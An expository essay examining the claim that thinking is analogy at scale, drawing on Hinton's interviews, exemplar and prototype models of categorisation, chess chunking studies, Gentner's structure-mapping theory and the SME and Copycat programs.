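# Is thinking analogy at scale? The claim and what it implies for human-level AI

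## What the claim says

According to the claim that thinking is analogy at scale, people perceive and reason by comparing what is in front of them with patterns stored from earlier experience. Proponents argue that artificial neural networks make the same kind of comparison in enormous numbers, so they can reach human-level cognition by growing. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued for decades that analogy is the core of thought. The idea that networks can get there by growing is newer, and AI researchers call it the scaling hypothesis.

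The best-known recent statement of the claim about the mind comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said that these networks were changing people's picture of themselves from a deliberate reasoner who can explain each conclusion to "a huge analogy machine" that compares "a gazillion different things" and reaches intuitive conclusions very quickly.

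Hinton was contrasting two designs for an intelligent system. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the last century, stores facts as unambiguous expressions and applies rules of logic to derive new ones. From "all birds have feathers" and "a crow is a bird", such a program derives "a crow has feathers". It can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". Hinton's alternative represents a word or a memory as a large pattern of activity across many neurons rather than a stored expression, and two patterns can be alike to any degree. In this view, words are pointers to the patterns, and people use them to communicate because they cannot show each other their brain states. Hinton's interest in the idea goes back to a school friend who told him about holograms, in which every part stores the whole image, so half a hologram still shows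 the full picture, but less sharply.

In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Hinton gives an example of the kind of thinking he means. Suppose someone must choose between two absurd statements: that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. Hinton says most men in his culture immediately find the first obviously less wrong. He explains that in those men's heads, the pattern for "cat" shares more features with the pattern for "woman" than with the pattern for "man". Their answer is false, and they reach it without logic, by matching stored patterns that can include stereotypes.

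Reasoning has a place in Hinton's picture, but it arrives late and works rather badly. On the science podcast StarTalk (2026) he described brains as "quite good at reasoning by analogy" and "not much good at reasoning", which people can't really do until their teens. (An example he gave Mounk sits awkwardly with that age. In it, a five-year-old believes there is a biggest number, thinks of adding one to it, and drops the belief.)

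### Weights, training and embeddings

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple, connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a number attached to it, called a weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's activity is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). In a simple case, f gives zero unless the sum is positive.

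Hinton likes to explain this with a unit that detects an edge in a picture. It takes input from six pixels, three in a left column and three in a right column. Say the left pixels have weights of +1 and the right pixels −1. If all six have a brightness of 0.9, the sum is 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 and the unit stays off. If the right column darkens to 0.1, the sum is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 and the unit turns on. The weights act as a small template, and the sum measures how well the input fits it. This is the simplest sense in which a network does matching. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges, such as two slanting lines that meet at a point and might be a beak. Later layers respond to a beak and an eye in the right relative position, and eventually to several signs of a bird at once.

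Nobody could set billions of weights by hand, so training finds them. The weights start out random, and the network might give a picture of a bird a 50 percent chance of being a bird. One could then change a single weight slightly, check whether the answers improved over a few hundred pictures, keep the change if they did, and move on to the next weight. Hinton told Mounk that this would work if it went on for billions of years. Backpropagation, which developers use in practice, sends the error at the output backwards through the network and computes for every weight at once whether raising or lowering it would help. Each step is meant to improve the estimate slightly, for example from 55 percent to 55.001 percent.

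A language model is a network trained to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples, and training can use trillions of them. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and related words have similar embeddings.

In the On the Media interview, Hinton credited embeddings with a joke that ChatGPT produced when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that all socks have certain inalienable rights from their manufacturer. The manufacturer has the same relation to socks as God has to people in the Declaration. This is analogy in the strict sense, because the relations correspond even though God and a sock manufacturer have few features in common. The judgement about cats and dogs is analogy in a looser sense,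 because it rests on a resemblance between bundles of features. Hinton's usage covers both, and he agreed when the interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, glossed analogical reasoning as "one thing is like another". But a system could be good at spotting resemblances and poor at mapping relations.

Hinton said on StarTalk that a network does not literally remember its training data. Its "stored patterns" are regularities that it finds in the data and applies to new cases, so it could recognise a unicorn without ever having seen one. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, a talk from late 2024, he gave a reason to expect analogies among those regularities. A language model has to fit a huge amount of information into comparatively few weights, and two facts with the same structure can share weights. His evidence was an exchange in which he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023,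 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The reply covered the differences in time and energy scales, then the common mechanism: a hotter heap generates heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster. Hinton thinks the model had probably formed the link during training. One exchange can't establish that, since the training data may already have contained the comparison.

### Three claims

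The view contains three separate claims, and arguments about it often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

- Claim A: human perception and reasoning consist of matching new input to stored patterns.
- Claim B: artificial neural networks work the same way.
- Claim C: enlarging such networks is enough for human-level cognition.

The claim that thinking is analogy at scale has strong and weak versions. Diau's *Rethinking Intelligence* argues for a strong one, in which language, causal reasoning, planning and social judgement all come down to "memory-driven pattern matching". Diau supports this partly with examples of mistakes. People judge a stranger by resemblance to a type and forget how rare the type is, or assume one event caused another because it came first. Diau interprets these as the errors a matching system would make when a surface likeness misleads it. Diau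 also points to successes, such as chess masters who recognise familiar positions where a novice would have to calculate.

This is decent evidence that people do a lot of pattern matching, but not that they do nothing else. Psychologists could identify the neglect of base rates as an error only because somebody worked out the right probability. Diau is also inconsistent on this point, asking in the title whether intelligence is "just" pattern matching but claiming in the introduction only that "much of human intelligence" works by retrieval.

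A weaker version of the claim is that most thinking, or a good part of it, is matching. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes something like this from personal experience, a shallow mode of thought that tries to complete the answer and is more pattern-matching than logical reasoning. The post still counts this as thinking and distinguishes it from driving a familiar route on autopilot. The description only makes sense if there is another mode of thought to compare it with.

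The claim could also mean that matching is the basis on which other thinking is built, and Hinton's longer explanations fit this version best. He told Mounk that language models reason by predicting a word, taking that word in as new input and predicting the next, with no special logical language inside. But he also gives reasoning a separate role, correcting intuition. His example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network rates positions and proposes moves without looking ahead. The program then plays out sequences of moves and replies, and if a promising move keeps ending in defeat, training adjusts the network to propose it less often. Hinton compares this playing out of moves to conscious reasoning and thinks people tune their intuitions in a similar way. If reasoning can overrule a match and then change what is stored,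 thinking involves more than the first match.

All of these versions become empty if "pattern" is defined too broadly. Diau counts structural patterns as well as surface ones, and even applying a rule involves recognising that a case meets the rule's condition. The useful difference between rules and matching is in how they handle unfamiliar input. A rule works on any case that meets its condition, however strange, while matching should get worse as cases resemble past ones less. Someone who knows how to add on paper can add two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has added before, using the same method as for any other numbers.

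The difficult part of claim B is the phrase "the same way". Hinton is emphatic about the general likeness. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls today's large AI systems much more similar to people than to computer programs, and in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says they work "very like the way we work". His reason is that programmers write only the learning procedure, and the network then extracts its structure from data. He also told Valence that language models are the best available account of how people understand sentences, since symbolic theories never worked as well. That is a reason to take the account seriously, but the best available account may still be wrong about the mechanism.

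Hinton's *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel ceremony described the new AI as better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. He is more cautious about learning, and told Mounk that whether brains and language models learn in similar ways is a "huge open question". By his figures, the largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, while a person has around a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds. Backpropagation suits a system with much experience and few connections, and nobody has shown convincingly how the brain could get the same information about which connections to strengthen. So claim B might be true of how a trained network handles a sentence but false of how it learned to do so.

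### What "enough" would mean

In claim C, scale means the amount of computation and data used to train a model, and the number of parameters (chiefly weights) it has. "Scale alone" means increasing these while keeping the learning method and training objective fixed. Training the same next-word predictor on a thousand times more text is scale alone. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which ChatGPT was based, was a change of method. Adding AlphaZero-style self-play to a next-word predictor would also be a change of method, even if it mainly supplied more data.

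Human-level cognition is the ability to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The definition includes learning because a system can know more than a person and still be worse at learning. Hinton described GPT-4 to Valence as a "not very good expert at everything" that knew thousands of times more than any one person. In the same talk, he said people still learn better from limited data.

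Hinton does not hold claim C in this strict form, though he gives scale a great deal of credit. He told Valence that the networks of the 1980s disappointed partly because of their design, but "it was mainly scale". Yet in an MIT Technology Review interview, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he expected AI to need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale. Five years later he told Mounk that nobody knows for sure whether making models bigger would be enough. It still improved them, he said, but the computing power and data were becoming hard to supply, and he expected more new ideas on the order of the transformer. In the Nobel Prize interview, he gave an even chance of AI smarter than people within roughly four to nineteen years. That forecast is therefore about the whole field, including all its future inventions.

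Claims A and B together also don't imply claim C. Suppose a network sorts pictures into "bird" and "not bird" exactly as people do. If it were made a million times larger and trained on every photograph ever taken, it would become excellent at recognizing birds, but it wouldn't learn to plan a journey, because its training objective doesn't reward planning. A defender of claim C can answer that predicting text is a far broader objective. Hinton argues similarly that a model cannot predict the first word of an answer well unless it understands the question. That may be right, but it adds a premise to A and B about what next-word prediction teaches.

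VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain* reports on a 2019 talk in which Hinton said that humans are neural nets, and that neural nets can do anything people can. If the brain is a neural network, then at least one kind of neural network has human-level cognition. But this similarly leaves open whether present training methods would ever produce such a network, at any size.

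Claim C could also be true if claim A were false. Even if people reason mostly by applying rules, and matching plays a minor part, they still write down their proofs, plans and arguments. A large enough network trained on that writing might learn to do equally good work by a different method, just as a computer multiplying in binary gets the same product as a child doing long multiplication in decimal. Human-level cognition is a matter of what a system can learn and do, so an experiment that refuted claim A would not by itself count against claim C.

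## Recognising things by their resemblance to stored examples

Hofstadter's case for claim A starts with perception, then moves to reasoning. In a 2001 essay, he objected to treating analogy as one special kind of reasoning, when in his view it is "everything, or very nearly so". Vision takes in millions of points of light and ends with a concept, such as "duck" or "Victorian house", so to perceive something is to have it trigger a category already in memory. The input can also be abstract. Someone who reads a news story about one group violently driving another out of a region may think "ethnic cleansing" even if the phrase isn't in it, and would think the same if they heard the story or read it in Braille. No duck or expulsion is exactly like an earlier one, so the category has to stretch slightly to fit the new case, which Hofstadter calls slippage. Every act of recognition is therefore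 an inexact match between something new and something stored, and Hofstadter holds that such matching is analogy-making.

One of Hofstadter's examples is the word "shadow". The dry country east of a mountain range lies in its rain shadow, and one could call the green circle under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow. A girl who swims for her school may be in the shadow of a mother who swam in the Olympics. Hofstadter suggests that a war casts a shadow on a population, because the dead have no children and the gap in births takes decades to fill. He finds no sharp line between the standard uses and the ones he made up, and concludes that a concept is "a package of analogies".

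Rain shadows, snow shadows and population shadows are better evidence for Hofstadter's thesis than the duck is. In each, something flows, an obstacle stops it, and less of it reaches the region beyond. These parts correspond from one case to the next, so the cases are analogous in the strict sense. Recognising a duck may require only a close resemblance in shape and colour. Hofstadter counts both kinds of match as analogy because both are inexact.

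His research group goes a step further. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* draws no distinction between the memory of a single event and a concept. Hofstadter has an example from his own life. He once stood at the far end of a pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping against the odds that an old friend would spot him there. Some fifteen years later he was trying to make an anagram of a colleague's surname with a clever trick involving a silent "k", and at the moment he realised that it probably wouldn't work, the pier came back to him. (He builds a whole cycle of thought out of such retrievals, each setting off the next.)

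### The arithmetic of resemblance

If one remembered episode can serve as a concept, a category might just be a collection of remembered cases. Psychologists call this exemplar theory. According to its main rival, prototype theory, people store a summary of each category, usually its average, and compare new things with that.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item works as a cue that retrieves similar items from memory, and the person gives it the category they had. They noted that this mechanism is "in a sense, a device for reasoning by analogy". The psychologist Robert Nosofsky later extended their theory into the generalized context model, which treats each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size and colour. In a simple version with two features, the distance between two items is

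d = (weight on size × difference in size) + (weight on colour × difference in colour)

The weights represent how much attention the person pays to each feature, and they add up to 1. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × d)

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and the constant c sets how fast similarity drops as the distance between items grows. The model's predicted chance that someone puts a new item in category A is the item's total similarity to all the stored A exemplars, divided by its total similarity to the stored exemplars of every category.

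Suppose someone has stored one exemplar of A and one of B, and c is 1. A new item differs from the A exemplar by 2 units, in colour only, and from the B exemplar by 1 unit, in size only. If the person pays equal attention to both features, the weights are 0.5 each and the distances are 1 to A and 0.5 to B. The similarities are exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the chance of choosing A is 0.37 / 0.98 ≈ 0.38. Now suppose the items stay the same but the person attends mostly to size, with a weight of 0.9 on size and 0.1 on colour. The distances become 0.2 to A and 0.9 to B, the similarities become 0.82 and 0.41, and the chance of choosing A rises to about 0.67.

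The constant c matters too. With equal weights and c = 5, the chance of choosing A falls to about 0.08, because a steeper drop in similarity lets the nearest exemplar dominate. (The attention step in a transformer uses very similar arithmetic.)

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the similarities on separate features multiply. Medin and Schaffer had already built multiplication into their theory, and they illustrated the reason with a mannequin. It resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody concludes that it is one. If people added up the resemblances, shape, size and clothing might outweigh the fact that the mannequin isn't alive. When the similarities multiply, a near-zero value on one feature makes the whole product close to zero.

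### Tests against prototypes

After people learn to sort a set of patterns, they classify the average pattern of a category, which they have never seen, about as well as the patterns they trained on. Early experiments showing this seemed to favour prototypes, but Medin and Schaffer pointed out that exemplar theory predicts it too, since the average is close to many of the stored examples.

They needed categories for which the two theories made different predictions. In their first experiment, each item had four features with two possible values, written here as 1 or 0. Category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. The central patterns are 1111 for A and 0000 for B, and a prototype model predicts that they are equally easy to classify. But the item most similar to 0000 is 0100, which is also in B, while the item most similar to 1111 is 1011, which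 is in B rather than A. Exemplar theory therefore predicts more mistakes on 1111. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, for example, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.88 for 0000 and 0.78 for 1111. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and drawings of faces, exemplar theory fit the results better.

Such categories are very artificial. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, used types of igneous rock, which are real categories that few people know. They taught 67 novices ten types from nine photographs each, with feedback after every answer. The test added new photographs. Some showed other rocks of the same types, and some showed altered copies of the training rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues rotated the copies, trimmed their outlines and made them lighter or darker, so that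 people could tell them from the originals but might still be reminded of the originals. The copies were about as far from the category average as the other new rocks, so a prototype model predicts no advantage for them. But people classified the copies more accurately overall, straight after training and a week later. Two of the ten types, basalt and diorite, did not show this pattern.

The exemplar model also predicted individual answers better. It scored 39,952 on the immediate test, against 45,304 for the prototype model and 41,090 for a prototype model with added rote memory of training items. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises extra parameters. But the exemplar model underestimated how well people classified the ordinary new rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that the participants had noticed useful features that the model lacked.

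Photographs of familiar things gave the opposite result. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. They took the features for their models from neural networks trained to recognise images. For comparison, they also tried a hand-engineered set and one from a network that had learned without labels. A prototype model fitted best for every set of features, though all the models fitted human judgements poorly with either comparison set. The prototype model's success surprised them, because it makes one comparison per category and their exemplar model made a thousand. They suggest that long experience shapes the features people use until natural categories separate cleanly and an average is enough to tell them apart. Artificial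 categories may cut across those features, so that remembering individual cases helps.

Nosofsky and colleagues replied that the successful prototype models had a distance function with ten times as many adjustable parameters as the one in the best exemplar model. But Battleday and colleagues had penalised extra parameters, and a prototype model still came out ahead. Nobody knows which cats and trucks the participants had seen in their lives, and that problem is harder to fix. The rock experiment avoided it by controlling every example.

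Both models work by matching, so Hofstadter could accept either, and their disagreement matters less for claim A than the failure to explain where the features come from. Nosofsky's group placed the rocks in a space by asking people how similar pairs of rocks looked and having them rate features such as holes and greenness. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, object that this kind of model relies on the human ability it is supposed to explain. It also can't classify cats until somebody has collected the same kinds of judgements about cats.

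A good fit also doesn't show that the brain keeps a separate record of each example. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, proposed that category learning works by changing the strength of connections between the cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. If so, people could behave as the exemplar formula predicts even though the examples existed only as changes in those connections, much as Hinton says a network's training data survives in its weights.

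### Chunks on a chessboard

Bennett and Gobet prefer to explain concepts by chunking, the grouping of small elements into larger familiar units that memory can treat as one. Hofstadter relies on chunking too. He speculates that babies don't remember events because their concepts are too small to cover a whole event, and that years seem to pass faster with age because adults divide them into fewer, larger chunks. The best-known evidence for chunking comes from chess.

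In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed positions from real games for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. On middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't have a generally better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of four or five pieces, and that he could hold about as many groups in mind as anyone else.

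Chase and Simon used timing to identify the groups. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they usually placed pieces within two seconds of each other after a single glance, and took longer when they glanced again. Chase and Simon used the same two-second boundary to divide what players recalled from memory into groups. The master's results on a further nine positions suggest that the groups mattered more than memories of whole games. He recognised four of the positions but recalled them only slightly better than the rest, at 83 percent against 79.

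The sample was tiny, and the result for random boards needed a correction. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis in which Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon pooled later experiments and found that experts keep a slight but reliable advantage even on random boards. This fits chunking quite well, since a random board will sometimes contain a small, familiar group of pieces by chance.

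Studies of chess support the idea that matching plays a substantial role in skilled thought. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters don't examine more moves than weaker players, but start with better ones. However, masters still analyse those moves further. Chase and Simon also believed that practice turns slow, deliberate deduction into fast perception. If they are right, experts have some of the patterns they match because they once worked something out by other means.

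### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explained very little. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he attacked the idea that two marks are the same letter because they look more alike than marks for different letters do. A small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". If the marks need only be alike in a certain respect, somebody has to say which respect, and that is hard without already knowing which marks are the same letter. Goodman also gave the example of luggage at an airport, where a spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, a pilot their weight and a passenger their destination. Each would group the bags differently, and none would be wrong about which were similar.

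The worked case above has this problem. The chance of choosing A rose from 0.38 to 0.67 with no change in the items, so a good part of the explanation lies in whatever sets the weights. Some categories show this clearly. Car keys, a cat and a university diploma have almost nothing in common until someone is choosing what to rescue from a burning house, and by then the purpose has already determined which feature is relevant.

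The psychology paper *Respects for Similarity* treats Goodman's objection as potentially very damaging because people's judgements of similarity are often flexible. If the perceptual system rigidly fixed the relevant features, psychologists could use "similarity" as shorthand for similarity as perception measures it. The paper answers that the process of comparing two things itself fixes the respects in which they are compared, in a systematic way that psychologists can study. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) also grants that Goodman had valuable insights, but argues that modern mathematical accounts of similarity should not be dismissed wholesale.

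Exemplar theorists have their own answer, which assumes that people learn to attend to whatever best separates the categories in front of them. One can then work out roughly where attention should go from the categories themselves, before anyone has made a judgement. This works well for a laboratory task with feedback, but less well for the burning house, where people know what to take without having practised on earlier fires. In the rock experiment, Nosofsky and colleagues still had to estimate five of the weights from the answers they wanted to predict.

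### Classifying against resemblance

Even when it is settled which features to compare, people sometimes put a thing in the category it resembles less. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, about halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. People tended to judge it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because quarters are all the same size while a pizza can be almost any size. Rips also described a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after contact with toxic waste. People judged it more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird.

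In *Ties That Bind*, Livingston, Andrews and Dwyer produced a related split in the laboratory, where the boundary between two names fell in a different place from the boundary based on similarity.

In simpler perceptual experiments, people seem able to categorise an item either by matching it to stored examples or by considering how much each category varies, which is awkward for the view that they only use matching. They learn one tightly clustered category and one that varies a lot, and then see an item in between. Ordinarily, they choose the tight category if its members are more similar to the item, as exemplar models predict, and a defender of matching can cite this result. But when the experimenter makes the difference in variability more obvious, people choose the more variable category for the same item.

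The defender could also say that people have stored the fact that mints make coins to a fixed size, and that they match the three-inch object against this fact. Perhaps they do, but the fact is a rule, not an example of a quarter, and it excludes the object however much it looks like a quarter. If rules count as stored patterns and applying them counts as matching, then no result could contradict the claim, including Rips's.

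### What the claim has to rule out

Hofstadter's broad use of "analogy" has the same weakness. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition sees a continuum from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in a friend's love life, to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she used to cure. The group calls all of this analogy-making, which it defines as recognising what something most centrally "is". But no two situations are identical, so on this definition every act of recognition is an analogy, whatever happens in the brain. Even if psychologists proved that people identify even numbers by applying a rule to the last digit, recognising that digit would still count as analogy, because the printed digit would differ slightly from every digit they had seen before.

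Hofstadter admits that his view may be too ambitious and even somewhat wrong, and says many good ideas start out by claiming too much. He compares his essay to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which also tried to get readers to see familiar facts in a new way. A new way of seeing facts can be useful without being testable, and Hofstadter's has led his group to build working computer models of analogy-making. But anyone using claim A to argue about what AI can do needs a testable version.

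To test the claim that people recognise things by their resemblance to stored examples, its defenders have to specify what people store, which features count and how heavily, before they look at the judgements they hope to explain. The claim then makes predictions that could turn out to be false. A new item close to one particular stored example should have an advantage over an equally typical item without such a neighbour, and the results with the altered rocks fit this prediction. People should also not put an item in one category when the model measures it as more similar to another, and Rips's pizza is a problem for this prediction. Finally, accuracy should fall as items become less like anything in memory, even when a simple condition is still enough to determine the answer.

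Only the last prediction separates matching from rules, and exemplar models mostly don't cover it. Their supporters generally accept that people can apply an explicit rule they are given. They built and tested the models on tasks where people learn categories from examples and choose their own strategy. Matching does very well on those tasks, but the tasks are a small part of what claim A covers.

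## Mapping relations from one situation to another

In 1911 the physicist Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The nucleus relates to an electron as the Sun does to a planet. It is much heavier and attracts the electron, which in Rutherford's model revolves around it. An exemplar model that compared the nucleus and the Sun by size, colour and temperature would put them very far apart and fail to capture the shared relations that made the comparison useful.

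Changing the attention weights wouldn't solve this, even if one set the weights on colour and temperature to zero. "Revolves around" is a relation between two things, with a direction, rather than a feature of one thing like "yellow". A list of features containing "Sun", "planet" and "revolving" would be the same whether the planet revolved around the Sun or the Sun around the planet. To see that the nucleus corresponds to the Sun rather than to the planet, a person has to keep track of which thing revolves around the other.

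The psychologist Dedre Gentner built a theory of analogy on this point. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives the example "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". It doesn't matter how many features 3 shares with 2. Replacing the second half with "200 is to 400" makes the analogy no worse, although 3 is more like 2 than like 200. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that doesn't strengthen the analogy.

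### Gentner's theory

Gentner describes a situation as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). Some relations connect whole statements, and the most important of these is CAUSE. An analogy carries relations from a familiar situation, the base, to a less familiar one, the target, and mostly leaves attributes behind. It has to meet two conditions:

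- One-to-one pairing: each item in the base has at most one partner in the target, and the reverse.
- Matched arguments: if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, role by role.

Several mappings may meet both conditions. Gentner proposes that people then prefer the one that carries over a connected system of relations, rather than a collection of separate facts. (She calls this preference systematicity. Philosophers use the same word for something else, the fact that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.)

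The preference explains why "more massive than" carries over from the Sun to the nucleus while "hotter than" doesn't. The force between the Sun and a planet is

F = G × (mass of Sun) × (mass of planet) / R²

where R is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body accelerates more and does the revolving. If the planet were the heavier of the two, the Sun would revolve around it. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution all constrain each other, and equations of nearly the same form connect them in the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the formula for the force. Temperature has no place in these equations. Gentner doesn't assume that people know the equations, only that they have some sense of which facts depend on each other.

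The theory also separates analogy from other comparisons by what carries over:

| Comparison | Attributes | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
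| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

In an abstraction, unlike an analogy, the base has almost no attributes to discard. Its objects are placeholders, such as "the central object", and applying it is very close to applying a rule. Gentner treats the difference between an analogy and a general law as one of degree. Supporters of claim A could therefore say that rules are just analogies with the details removed, but critics could equally say that a good analogy works because it contains a rule.

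People seem to map in roughly this way. Adults who interpret analogies tend to mention relations and omit attributes, and they rate an analogy as sounder if the two situations share a connected system of relations. In one experiment, the psychologists Arthur Markman and Gentner showed people two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and one of a man repairing a robot. People can match the robot with the other robot, or match the repairing robot with the repairman. Related experiments suggest that they don't mix the two kinds of match.

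Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, extended the theory to ordinary resemblance, arguing that "similarity is like analogy". If they are right, people use the same process to see that two ducks are alike and that an atom is like a solar system. That would support Hofstadter's version of claim A, which treats recognition and reasoning as a continuum. But it would also mean that a weighted distance between feature lists can't fully describe how people match things.

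### The structure-mapping engine at work

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program, SME, and ran it on a simplified version of Rutherford's analogy. The description of the solar system contained these facts:

- Gravity causes the Sun to attract the planet.
- This attraction, together with the Sun's greater mass, causes the planet to revolve around the Sun.
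- The Sun is hotter than the planet.

The description of the atom contained these:

- Opposite charges cause the nucleus to attract the electron.
- The nucleus has more mass than the electron.
- The electron revolves around the nucleus.

Nothing in the second description explains why the electron revolves.

SME begins with local matches. A relation can match only a relation with the same name, such as "attracts" with "attracts". Different quantities, such as mass and temperature, can match each other, so both "the Sun has more mass than the planet" and "the Sun is hotter than the planet" can match "the nucleus has more mass than the electron". SME then uses each match between relations to find possible matches between the things they relate. From "attracts", it pairs the Sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It pairs objects only when matching relations support the pair,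 which limits the number of possibilities.

Some of these local matches contradict each other. The mass of the nucleus can't correspond to both the Sun's mass and the Sun's temperature, for example, so SME marks those two matches as incompatible. It also removes any match whose parts don't correspond. Both descriptions include a cause of the attraction, but gravity and opposite charge are different relations, so the two causal statements don't match. SME merges the remaining matches into the largest sets without contradictions, and each set is one interpretation of the analogy.

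Next, SME looks for statements about the solar system that it can carry over to the atom. In the best interpretation, the attraction, the greater mass and the revolving all match relations in the atom. The description of the solar system also states that the first two cause the third, but the description of the atom has no equivalent statement. SME copies the statement over with the names changed, which produces the new idea that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

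Finally, SME scores the interpretations. Each match passes 80 percent of its score down to the matches between its parts, so a match between relations with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.4 to each pair below it. Pairs with a lot of matched structure above them therefore score high, and SME adds up the scores in each interpretation. The standard reading of Rutherford's analogy got 6.03. A second interpretation paired the same objects but matched the difference in temperature with the difference in mass, and it got 4.04 because temperature connects to nothing else in the description. The third paired the Sun's mass with the electron's mass and got 1.87. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that temperature would win if someone were using the solar system to explain a home heating system instead of the atom.

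SME cannot check whether the statement it copies is true. Physicists once supposed that light waves must travel through a medium, the ether, because other waves need one. Their conclusion was wrong even though the mapping was good. Falkenhainer and colleagues leave the checking to other programs. In Gentner's theory, checking is also a separate stage, in which people test an inference against their other knowledge and their purpose. So even if all analogies work as SME does, mapping is only one part of reasoning by analogy. Claim A is true only if checking is also a form of matching.

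### Copycat and its slipping concepts

Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a different approach with Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* gives an example: if "abc" changes to "abd", what does "pqrs" change to?

The natural answer is "pqrt", but several others fit the example. If the rule is to replace the last letter with a "d", the answer is "pqrd". If it is to replace every "c" with a "d", "pqrs" stays the same. The letter that changed in "abc" was both the third and the last. In "pqrs" these are different letters, so a solver who focuses on the third gets "pqss". Choosing between these answers means deciding which role matters. Mitchell jokes in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) that people who truly preferred a literal "d" would have been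 eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene, but she admits that she can't prove the popular answer is better in a domain with no practical consequences.

Copycat starts with the bare strings and a network of concepts, including "successor", "rightmost" and "group". Many small procedures work on the strings in a partly random order. One might detect that "b" follows "a" in the alphabet, and another might join "a", "b" and "c" into a rising sequence. A third might tentatively match "c" with "s" because both come last. Once enough of these relations, groups and matches are consistent with one another, the program can describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and apply this to "pqrs".

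Other puzzles require replacing a concept with a related one, the slippage Hofstadter finds in everyday concepts. If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "kji" change to? Replacing the rightmost letter with its successor gives "kjj", which ignores that "kji" runs backwards. Most people let "rightmost" slip to "leftmost" and answer "lji". Some let "successor" slip to "predecessor" and answer "kjh". In Copycat, weighted links between concepts make some slips easier than others. Each concept also has a "depth", and deep concepts slip less readily.

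Copycat's search is probabilistic. *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, by Mitchell and Hofstadter, describes a number called temperature that measures how well organised the program's picture of the problem is and controls how random its next steps are. At first the temperature is high and the program tries many things. As a coherent picture forms, the temperature falls and the program concentrates on what looks promising. Mitchell compares this to ants looking for food. Most follow the strongest scent trails, but a few always wander off at random, so the colony can still find something new.

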